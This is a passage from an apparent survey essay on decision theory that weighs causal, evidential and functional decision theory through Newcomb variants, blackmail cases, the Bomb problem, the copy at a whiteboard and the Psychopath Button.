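Wells offers a different explanation, using a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but instead of a predictor there is an observer who looked at the agent yesterday and filled the opaque box if her eyes seemed blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue becomes far richer than Green, but would have gained another $1,000 each month by taking both boxes. EDT also recommends taking both, since someone who knows the colour of her own eyes learns nothing about it from her choice.

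Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks for a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. According to Wells, one-boxers owe their money to this property, just as Blue owes his to his eyes. On this view, one-boxers had better opportunities than two-boxers and wasted $1,000 by taking only one box.

The comparison is good but not decisive. The observer doesn't care what Blue will choose, whereas the predictor looks for the neural property only because it shows what the agent will choose. An evidential decision theorist will think this difference matters, but a causal decision theorist will think it doesn't, because the agent can no more affect yesterday's scan than Blue can affect his eye colour.

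Suppose that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and that the predictor is wrong about one person in each group:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 99 people get $1,000,000 each | 1 person gets $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 1 person gets nothing | 99 people get $1,000 each |

One-boxers are $979,000 richer on average than two-boxers, but among people who faced the same contents, two-boxers are $1,000 richer in both rows.

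Doctors see this pattern when they give a treatment mainly to their sickest patients. Treated patients may die more often overall than untreated ones, even though the treatment helps both the mildly and the severely ill. A sensible doctor compares patients who were equally ill before treatment, and the causal decision theorist thinks we should similarly compare people whose boxes had the same contents. An evidential decision theorist can agree about the doctor, who knows how ill each patient is, but point out that the agent doesn't know what is in the box.

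In Gallow (2021), *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer who has heard the taunt decides that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. By that measure, the two-boxer can presumably take credit for an extra $1,000, while the one-boxer can't take credit for the predictor's million. The measure fits the causal view of the problem very well, so it won't persuade a one-boxer.

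In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that CDT's followers do better than FDT's among people who are already facing blackmail, or who can already see a million dollars in a transparent box. He would test a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. When a reader objected that FDT's followers seldom face blackmail, Schwarz replied that he couldn't prove his own test was better.

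### Did the two-boxers have an opportunity?

The causal reply relies on the claim that most two-boxers never had an opportunity to get the million. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that many philosophers can't consistently say this. He starts from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. Jones is about to vote for Obama or McCain by pressing one of two buttons. A neurosurgeon, Black, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern that always occurs before Jones chooses McCain. If the pattern occurs, Black will make Jones choose Obama instead. It never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

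In Ahmed's first variation on the example, Black can't control Jones's brain but can reprogram the voting machine so that, if the pattern occurs, both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones then has an opportunity to press the McCain button, but still has none to record a vote for McCain. In the second variation, the machine pays out money instead of recording votes. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this, presses the Obama button and gets $1,000.

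This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing the McCain button corresponds to one-boxing. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press that button, but no opportunity to press it without getting the million, because Black stood ready to prevent that. So Jones did have an opportunity to get the million.

A causal decision theorist can answer that the pattern was already absent when Jones chose, so he would have got nothing by pressing the other button. But if she says this, she should probably also say that Jones could have voted for McCain in the original example, because the chip would have had nothing to detect. Some philosophers will accept that. Ahmed claims only that a person can't deny that Jones had an opportunity in the voting case and then excuse two-boxers because they lacked one. His argument makes "opportunity" look less like a neutral way to decide which comparison is fair,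 though it doesn't refute CDT.

### Where each theory makes its change

The dispute is easier to state with a causal graph like Spohn's, but with the agent's decision rule in place of her decision:

decision rule → act → payoff

decision rule → prediction → contents of the box → payoff

A mechanised causal graph shows both events and the mechanisms that determine them. MacDermott and colleagues use such graphs to distinguish decision theories in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism behind the act is the agent's decision rule.

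To evaluate one-boxing, a causal decision theorist changes the act and cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the prediction stays the same. An FDT agent changes the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction. An evidential decision theorist leaves the graph unchanged and supposes she has learned that she will take one box. She infers from this what her rule must be like, and from the rule what the predictor probably did.

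Each way of measuring success matches one of these procedures. Comparing people whose boxes had the same contents amounts to changing the act alone. Averaging over everyone who takes one box amounts to learning the act. Giving people different decision rules before the prediction and seeing who gets rich amounts to changing the rule. Choosing a measure of success therefore means choosing what to hold fixed, which is what the theories disagree about. Someone who wants success to settle the dispute needs an independent reason for choosing one measure.

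### Testing theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, looks for such a reason in scientific method. He thinks decision theorists should invent theories as engineers do, test them as scientists do, and worry about foundations only afterwards. He takes the idea partly from Schelling, who discussed a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they agree. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so it implies that they should choose at random and win half the time. But most people say heads, and they win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational one, whatever its rationale.

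Greene's experiments are thought experiments. We describe what the agent believes, suppose that the real chances match her beliefs, and work out how people would do on average. As in a drug trial, we vary one thing and control for whatever it doesn't influence. If we vary the act, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, whether the opaque box stays closed or is made transparent. If we vary the decision theory that people use, those whose theory recommends one box come out far ahead in both versions, because the predictor responds to the theory they have. The test doesn't favour giving up cigarettes in the smoking lesion case. Adopting a theory that forbids smoking doesn't change who has the lesion, so people would only lose the pleasure of smoking.

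Greene prefers to vary the theory because he finds it odd to treat rationality as a handicap. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all stop a person from getting what she wants, but he thinks that among people equal in these respects, those who do best should be the most rational. He also denies that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it rewards people it expects to take one box, and whether taking one box is irrational is still in dispute.

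The causal decision theorist can reply that an empty box is bad luck too. She can also accept the experiment's result, since CDT itself favours becoming a one-boxer before the prediction. Greene also claims that an act is rational if the most successful theory recommends it. His experiment doesn't test this claim, and Parfit and MacAskill would reject it for the reasons they gave about the traveller in the desert.

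Greene also starts the experiment only when the agent can adopt a decision theory. This matters for past-initiated problems. If somebody made the prediction before she was born, no theory she adopts can influence it, so comparing different agents' wealth would test whatever process produced them. Greene calls this a fascinating question but says it has nothing to do with the agents' rationality. His approach therefore gives us no grounds for criticising CDT in these cases, where its followers seemed hardest to persuade.

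Greene finds that most existing theories fall short even in easier cases. McClennen's resolute chooser takes both boxes if she hears about the game only after the prediction, because she had no chance to make a plan beforehand. The causal version of Meacham's rule depends on the agent's initial credence that she is living before the prediction. If that credence is below about 0.001, the rule recommends taking both boxes, even though one-boxers end up richer. Greene thinks FDT might avoid this difficulty.

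### Fair problems and unfair ones

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. A problem is fair, in their sense, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. They need some such restriction because, as Schwarz notes, somebody might offer FDT's followers only bad options and CDT's followers excellent ones.

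It seems reasonable to ignore cases where someone punishes people just for following a particular theory. Greene compares this to a poisoner who attacks only the patients taking a certain flu medicine. Those patients will do worse than the ones on a placebo, but that doesn't show that the medicine is ineffective. Like Yudkowsky, Greene counts Newcomb's problem as legitimate because the predictor doesn't care why anyone takes one box.

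Schwarz's more serious objection is about the word "depends". If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz thinks there may be a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

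Schwarz also describes a problem, Procreation, in which FDT's followers do badly although nobody is punishing them. A man is sure having children would make him miserable. He also believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he has a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would in his place. A defender of FDT could object that Schwarz is comparing only people who have already been born, but they would again be disagreeing about what to hold fixed.

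A practical test wouldn't necessarily favour FDT either. Schwarz says if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people. It would cooperate with its twin out of concern for it. A CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they would hardly ever face that problem.

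### Poor evidential decision theorists

Evidential decision theorists also end up poorer than some other people. Like causal decision theorists, they take both boxes if the boxes are transparent. People who would take only one box even then usually find it full and leave richer, so they can ask evidential decision theorists why they aren't rich. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius called these one-boxers "insane".

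An evidential decision theorist who can look inside the opaque box before choosing will pay not to look, because looking would lead her to take both boxes. Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking if the predictor is 90% accurate. If the fee is small, though, she still ends up richer than a causal decision theorist.

Lewis looked for a case that would let him use the taunt against one-boxers. As Wells explains, the evidential decision theorist would have to see that the choice she considered irrational would be richly rewarded in advance. Lewis concluded that no such case could exist, because a choice that is reliable evidence of riches is rational by her own standard.

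Arntzenius tried a different argument in 2008. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, an evidential decision theorist must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she learns that she will win, she expects to gain $2 by betting on the Red Sox and only $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she learns that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox instead of $2 on the Yankees. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, whereas someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents.

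Wells agrees with Ahmed and Price that Arntzenius's argument fails. People who bet on the Red Sox do better than those who bet on the Yankees, both among people who hear that they will win and among people who hear that they will lose. Arntzenius gets his result by combining the averages from before the announcement with the choices people make after it. CDT also doesn't reliably recommend the Yankees, because someone who knows that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees will conclude that the Red Sox are going to win.

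Wells's own case, Newcomb Coin Toss, avoids that instability. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but can choose whether to pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. A predictor then guesses which she will do and sets a light. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the light goes on. If it contains the bill and the predictor expects her to pay, the light stays off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

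If the predictor is perfect, an evidential decision theorist who has looked at the light will value her options like this:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, paying is a sure sign that the box contains the cheque, while taking the box for free leaves a one in three chance of the bill. When the light is off, taking the box for free is a sure sign of the bill. So she pays for the box either way. But before she looks, she can work out that people who pay lose $2,000 on average and people who take the box for free gain $1,000. She therefore pays the fee, takes the box without looking at the light, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist takes the box for free whatever the light shows, so she doesn't need to pay the fee and gains $1,000 on average.

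Since everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, Wells concludes that the evidential decision theorist is poor because of her choices. The evidential decision theorist could reply that those who pay for the box do better than others who see the same light, just as two-boxers reply that they do better than one-boxers whose boxes have the same contents. But the causal decision theorist does better overall, and is also $3,000 better off than someone who pays for a box with the same contents.

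In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed replies that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. He finds four possible decision problems in the example, and says that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each, though they typically have better opportunities. According to Weatherson, part of the objection is that the two agents don't face the same choice when deciding whether to pay the fee, because they have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the agents in Newcomb's problem have different evidence too, since the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If that makes a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT is unfair as well.

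A defender of EDT might also blame the loss on the agent's inability to bind herself to take the box for free after seeing the light. Wells replies that the causal decision theorist makes money even though she can't bind herself either.

In another of Weatherson's examples, the agents have the same evidence at the point where their choices differ. A player sees how a fair coin lands and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who can't see the coin, but has predicted the player's plan, then guesses how it landed. On heads, "Up" pays 400 if the demon guesses wrong and 40 if it guesses right, while "Down" pays nothing, so everyone says "Up". On tails, "Up" pays 40 or 28 depending on the guess, while "Down" pays 44 if the demon guesses tails and nothing otherwise.

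On tails, an evidential decision theorist says "Down" and expects 44, because the demon will have foreseen her plan and will guess correctly. But the same plan tells the demon when the coin has landed heads, so she gets only 40 then. Her average is 42. Under a version of CDT that Gallow has defended, the player says "Up" either way, and the demon has to guess at random. The player's average is

(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

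Weatherson doesn't use this to argue for Gallow's theory. If we replace the 400 with any positive amount below 60, both players choose as before, but the evidential decision theorist ends up richer. So the size of a prize on heads determines which player ends up richer, although their theories disagree only about what to do on tails. Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists can't coherently use the argument from wealth. He leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT can, since they already care about which plan would have been best from the start.

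### When the excuse runs out

Comparisons of wealth are sometimes good evidence. If two people repeatedly face the coin-toss box with no predictor or light, and one pays $3,000 each time for what the other takes for free, the one who pays is plainly choosing badly. He does worse overall, and also worse among people whose boxes have the same contents, so both sides can accept this evidence without first agreeing on which comparison is right.

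Differences in wealth can also count against CDT in cases where two-boxers' usual excuse isn't available. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* describes a predictor called the Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater expected her to take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Whatever the agent's credences, the two boxes' U-values add up to $100, so at least one box has a U-value of at least $50 and CDT recommends against the envelope. But people who choose a box usually get nothing, while people who choose the envelope always get $40.

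A causal decision theorist can't say here that the predictor gave her worse opportunities, because she usually has a box with $100 in front of her, while people who take the envelope usually face two boxes with $50 each. She can still reply, as she did to the seller's offer, that one of the boxes was the best choice, but that reply helps her no more here than it did there. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should take the envelope and that the causal formula is wrong.

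They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The Frustrater gives a causal decision theorist a reason to doubt that she should always maximise U, even if it made its prediction before she could choose anything. But it doesn't give her a reason to think she could have had the million. To make the one-boxers' wealth a reason of that kind, a critic would have to show that she should compare herself with people whose boxes were full when hers was empty.

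## What do the intuitive verdicts about blackmail and similar cases say?

Comparisons of wealth can't settle the dispute until both sides agree on whom to compare, so critics of every theory also rely on intuitive verdicts, which are judgements, made without argument, that a particular act is right in a particular case. People disagree especially sharply about blackmail. Some find it obvious that the victim should pay, while others think paying is the mistake that gets people blackmailed.

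### Donald and Stormy

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that Donald has committed an indiscretion and that Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he exposes her, everyone will learn that she is a blackmailer, but also what he did. Both would suffer, and Donald would rather pay. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she knew that he would expose her however much it hurt him, she would leave him alone.

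Once Stormy has made her demand, CDT recommends that Donald pay, because paying has better effects than exposure. EDT also recommends paying, since he already knows about the demand and paying isn't evidence of anything else bad. FDT recommends refusing, on the grounds that if his decision procedure led to refusal, Stormy would have foreseen this and never approached him.

Schwarz then lowers the price. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks you would be insane not to pay. You are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be, even if people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might receive a demand. You are also certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone else.

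Yudkowsky and Soares use a case called Mechanical Blackmail to argue that the victim should refuse to pay. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, only the payment can stop it. She predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay, and she runs the program only if she expects the money.

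CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. She doesn't run it against an FDT agent, who would refuse. CDT and EDT agents would pay for a chance to commit to refusing before the blackmailer made her prediction, although a CDT agent wouldn't pay for that chance in Retro Blackmail.

### How good the blackmailer's predictions must be

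Refusing is not always the better policy, even for someone who judges policies by their average results. Let c be the sum demanded and R the damage if the victim refuses. Let p be the probability that someone who would pay receives a threat, and r the probability that someone who would refuse receives one. On average, a payer loses p × c and a refuser loses r × R. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if r × R is less than p × c, which is to say

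r/p < c/R

In Mechanical Blackmail, c/R is $1,000/$1,000,000, or one in a thousand. A refuser who receives a threat loses a thousand times as much as a payer does, so refusing is better only if refusers receive threats less than a thousandth as often as payers do. The table applies this rule to several blackmailers, with R at $1,000,000 throughout. Only the figures in the third row come from Yudkowsky and Soares.

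| Demand | Payers threatened | Refusers threatened | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 99% | 1% | $990 | $10,000 | Pay |
| $1,000 | 99% | 0.01% | $990 | $100 | Refuse |
| $1,000 | 100% | 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| $1 | 100% | 0.09% | $1 | $900 | Pay |

Even if the blackmailer is right 99% of the time about both kinds of victim, as in the first row, it is better to be someone who pays her. In the third row, an FDT agent who receives a threat by mistake will refuse and lose $1,000,000, even though she knows that the blackmailer misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They also say that the agent would pay if the chance of a mistaken threat were 0.011%. That looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusers would lose only $110 on average.

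The last row bears on Schwarz's $1 version. Lowering the demand makes refusal look more foolish, but it also makes FDT less likely to recommend refusal. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and payers always receive the demand, FDT recommends refusal only if fewer than one refuser in a million receives it. Schwarz describes the blackmailer as extremely reliable but doesn't say whether she meets that threshold. If she doesn't, all three theories recommend paying the dollar.

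They also agree about a blackmailer who threatens everybody without considering who will pay. Then p equals r, and paying is the better policy whenever the demand is less than the damage. If instead the blackmailer never makes mistakes, r is zero, and refusing is the better policy however small the demand. But then nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat, so it is hard to say what we are judging when we ask whether she should refuse.

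The verdict "pay" also leaves open whether the blackmailer will come back and whether anyone else is watching. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $5,000. If he pays the $1,000 demanded, five other people will hear about it and each get another $1,000 out of him, but if he refuses, they will leave him alone. Paying costs him $6,000 and refusing costs him $5,000, so CDT tells him to refuse. CDT takes the discouragement of future blackmailers into account because it is an ordinary effect of refusing. Someone who says you should never give in to blackmail may be thinking of cases like this, and needn't disagree with CDT. Schwarz's second condition excludes such cases, but a reader has to remember that condition while judging the case.

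### Leaving $1,000 in plain sight

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes raises the same issue, but with a prize instead of a threat. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The first box contains $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both boxes were full. According to CDT and EDT, an agent who sees that both are full should take both.

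FDT tells her to take only the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who would leave the $1,000 behind in these circumstances can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

and someone who would take it can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The last $1,000 in the first sum comes from cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty. An FDT agent who sees that it is empty takes the other box, because in this version the predictor predicts only what she would do if both were full.

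Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both boxes, and Schwarz calls FDT's advice here insane too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker. In both cases, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 if she is predicted to then give up $1,000. Yet many people think that the traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording influences people's verdicts. One story draws attention to a pile of money and the other to a death in the desert. The traveller would also be betraying somebody who saved her life if she refused to pay.

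The point about betrayal weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for FDT. If people think the traveller should pay because she owes the driver, they may not be making a judgement about predictions. Before using their verdict to support FDT, we would need to know whether they would still tell her to pay if she had no debt to honour and cared only about her life and her money.

### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a case in which following FDT looks much worse than leaving $1,000 behind. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago predicted your choice by running a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion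 times. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict you again.

CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 and taking Right. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your procedure led to Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill considers this much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of the other two. Taking Left also violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, since you already know what you will get from each box.

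The rule about blackmail explains why the predictor has to be so accurate. People who take Left burn to death once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise pay nothing, while people who take Right almost always pay $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless you value your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If the predictor were wrong once in a million times, then according to FDT you should take Right if you valued your life at more than $100 million.

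Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that we should judge the act by the odds before the prediction. Those odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who takes Left will do better than someone who takes Right. He thinks complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet because it lost. Another commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the complaint to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

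These comparisons leave out the fact that the person reading the note knows about the bomb and can still take the other box. The gambler can't take back his bet, and the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash. A passenger who learned at the gate that the plane was going to crash should obviously stay off it, however safe flying is in general. Demski answers that a decision problem should include an account of how people come to be in it. Since it is part of the Bomb problem that hardly anyone who would take Left ever finds a bomb there, he thinks we are entitled to count all the people who don't. The two sides disagree about whether we are, so someone who starts from MacAskill's verdict won't be persuaded.

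A second group of replies targets Guaranteed Payoffs. Several commenters pointed out that, under this principle, the traveller in the city should keep her money, and one of them added a gamble. A good predictor offers you a fair coin toss on which you win $2 or lose $1. Nobody can force you to pay if you lose, but she will pay your winnings only if she predicted that you would have paid her after a loss. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average, and someone who wouldn't gains nothing. But once you have lost, you are certain to be $1 poorer if you pay, so paying violates Guaranteed Payoffs. MacAskill already accepts that the traveller should walk away and could say the same about the gambler, so the commenters' examples show only that the principle has a drawback.

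Other commenters thought that MacAskill hadn't fully specified the case, because he doesn't say what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it took Left, so the predictor must have misread the result, and taking Right is consistent with theories like FDT. If it saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Taking Left might then save the real you $100, as in the earlier argument about simulated agents in Newcomb's problem. But someone who cares only about what happens to the person now looking at the bomb would still take Right. One commenter said that such a person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, but agreed that if she hadn't, taking Right would be rational.

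Another reply is that the horror of the outcome may influence people's intuitions. One commenter imagined a button that gives you $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. He thought most people wouldn't press it, although they accept far greater risks for far less money. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This removes the horror, but you would then know that taking Left meant paying $1,000 instead of $100, and FDT would still recommend Left. The revised case is much like the one with transparent boxes, where most people already reject FDT's recommendation.

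### A predictor who goes by nationality

MacAskill also argues that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor doesn't have to study anyone's reasoning. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor fills the opaque box for anyone Scottish. She isn't running your decision procedure or anything like it, so FDT apparently treats the correlation like the one in the smoking lesion case and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that people who favour one-boxing never cared how the predictor makes her predictions, so FDT loses the verdict that was supposed to count in its favour.

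Several commenters had the opposite intuition. One said that an Englishman facing this predictor has no hope of the million, so he has no reason to leave the $1,000. EDT can agree. If nationality accounts for the whole correlation and he knows that he is English, his choice gives him no further evidence about the box, just as Wells's players learned nothing about their eye colour from their choices. So people who all take one box when the predictor reads minds may disagree about what to do when the predictor relies on nationality.

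### A copy at a whiteboard

Critics of CDT have their own cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy more vivid by letting the two players write on whiteboards. In his version, you and a perfect copy of you are deterministic computer programs in distant rooms, receiving exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000, and you each care only about your own money.

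Before choosing, you can experiment with the whiteboard. Whatever you write on yours will also appear on your copy's, because she is writing it too. Somebody could offer you $10 million to make the two boards different, and you would still fail. To make "hello" appear on her board, you need only write it on yours. Carlsmith concludes that it would be crazy to take the $1,000. You and your copy will make the same choice, so you can only get $1,000,000 or $1,000.

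According to EDT and FDT, you should send the money, while according to CDT, you should take the $1,000. CDT's advice about the whiteboard is perhaps even stranger. Suppose you would receive $10 if the word "hello" were on your copy's board, and that using your marker cost you a cent. According to CDT, writing "hello" would have no effect on the other board, so you should save the cent. Your copy would reason the same way, so both boards would stay blank.

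A causal decision theorist can accept that the boards will match and still defect. Lewis would have done so, and Schwarz includes cooperation in this kind of dilemma among FDT's insane recommendations. They can say that you don't control what the copy writes. She writes "hello" because of how somebody programmed her, and she would have written it even if your marker had run dry at the last moment. A critic will answer that the story doesn't allow a marker to run dry in just one room. Both descriptions of what would have happened are awkward in a deterministic case. If the program is in fact going to take the $1,000, its sending the money is incompatible with its code and inputs, and it isn't obvious what else we should imagine changing.

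The argument that the agent might be a simulation doesn't help CDT here. Even if you don't know which of the two programs you are, you care only about your own money, and by causal reasoning the other program's choice is fixed. The case for cooperating weakens as the copy becomes less exact. If the two programs differ slightly, they may stop matching as soon as they start to experiment, even if they would still make the same choice about the money. Carlsmith would still cooperate if the choices themselves were strongly correlated, but he admits that the feeling of controlling the other player is strongest when the boards match whatever you do.

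### The Psychopath Button

In 2007 Andy Egan published a case with no copies or predictors. A man can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, but he is also sure that almost nobody except a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that getting rid of psychopaths is worth 5 to him and that his own death is worth −100. If x is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing has a causal expected utility of

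U(press) = 5 − 100x

and not pressing has one of zero. If x is 1%, pressing is worth 4, so CDT tells him to press. But if 99% of the people who press are psychopaths, then

V(press) = 5 − 99 = −94

and EDT tells him to leave the button alone. Egan thought it plain that he should leave it alone, since if he presses he will almost certainly have killed himself.

FDT's answer depends on what makes someone a psychopath. If psychopathy is a condition that merely makes people more likely to press, an FDT agent should presumably treat it like the smoking lesion, keep x at 1%, and press. If being a psychopath partly means having a decision procedure that leads one to press such buttons, then an agent who supposes that his procedure leads to pressing must also suppose that he is a psychopath, so he should refrain.

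Spencer lists Arntzenius, Cantwell, Harper, Joyce and Williamson among the writers who have resisted such counterexamples. A common response is to have the agent recalculate during deliberation, as in Skyrms's version of CDT. The man starts to favour pressing, takes this as evidence that he is a psychopath, and finds pressing less attractive. He stops when x reaches 5%, because both options are then worth zero, and he is about 95% confident that he will leave the button alone. This is closer to Egan's verdict than simply pressing, but the man still has no reason to prefer the option that will keep him alive.

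A causal decision theorist can get closer by saying that we choose intentions. If the man formed an intention to press, he would conclude that he was probably a psychopath, realise that his life was at stake, and change his mind. If he can foresee this, he has no reason to bother forming the intention, so CDT tells him not to press. But this defence relies on his having good habits about when to reconsider, which the formula for U doesn't supply. A man who stuck to his first intention, and knew that he would, might still press.

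### An envelope with $40

In the Frustrater, which Spencer and Wells used against CDT, the agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. A predictor tries to leave empty whichever box she will take. The case doesn't require her to wonder what sort of person she is. CDT never recommends the envelope.

EDT recommends it if the predictor is right more than 60% of the time. Someone who takes a box gets nothing if the predictor foresaw her choice and at most $100 if it didn't, so a box is worth at most 0.4 × $100 = $40 to her at 60% accuracy, and less at higher accuracies. FDT should agree if the predictor works by modelling her decision procedure.

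Spencer reports a strong intuition that she should take the envelope, but he knows that some causal decision theorists, such as Joyce, remain unconvinced. He therefore supports the verdict with a second case, Two Rooms. An agent must enter either a room where she receives $35 or a room where she faces The Frustrater and can get $40 for certain. Spencer thinks that a rational agent would always prefer a choice in which she knows of an option worth $40 to a choice in which every option is worth $35.

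In the first room, an agent who knows that she follows CDT can foresee that in the second she would take one of the boxes and almost certainly find it empty, so entering the second room is worth about nothing to her. In one of Spencer's examples she thinks the Frustrater much less reliable, and entering is still worth only $26. Spencer accepts that taking the $35 is a sensible precaution for someone who chooses as she does. But he thinks she is mistaken in being someone who needs to protect herself from her own choices, since a perfectly rational agent would never need to.

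Spencer accepts the causal reply to cases like Newcomb Insurance, which is that an agent and her later self can be like two players whose interests conflict. But he points out that this reply doesn't work here. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to contain the $100, then she values either box at $50 and the envelope at $40, both before and after entering the second room. She stays out even though, by her own estimates, every plan that involves entering is worth more than $35.

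Yudkowsky and Soares find a similar oddity in Death in Damascus. Death can predict everything the agent does unless she decides by tossing a truly random coin. For $1 she can buy the coin and have a 50% chance of surviving, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. A CDT agent declines because, whatever she believes about where Death is waiting, she calculates that one of the two cities gives her at least a 50% chance without the coin. Yet she knows that Death will find her in whichever city she picks. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". As in The Frustrater, their verdict is much harder to dismiss as a preference for good news, because the agent passes up something she agrees would help her.

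### No theory keeps every verdict

EDT gives the verdicts that critics of CDT want about the whiteboard, the button and the envelope, but it gives bad verdicts in other cases. Besides refusing harmless cigarettes and paying in Evidential Blackmail, an EDT agent can go wrong when choosing between $1 and $100. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had struck her and that she would lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1. She makes this mistake only if she starts with an odd belief about herself, since an EDT agent who expects to take the $100 will take it. But an agent who follows CDT or FDT takes the $100 whatever she expects.

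For each case, the table gives the verdict that somebody has claimed is obvious and the recommendations of the three theories. It assumes that the predictors are accurate enough for FDT to treat them as described above, and that the smoker notices no craving that would make smoking permissible under EDT.

| Case | Claimed verdict | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, after the threat | Pay | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
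| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Bomb | Take Right | Take Right | Take Right | Take Left |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker, in the city | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Copy at a whiteboard | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Psychopath Button | Don't press | Press, at least at first | Don't press | Depends on what a psychopath is |
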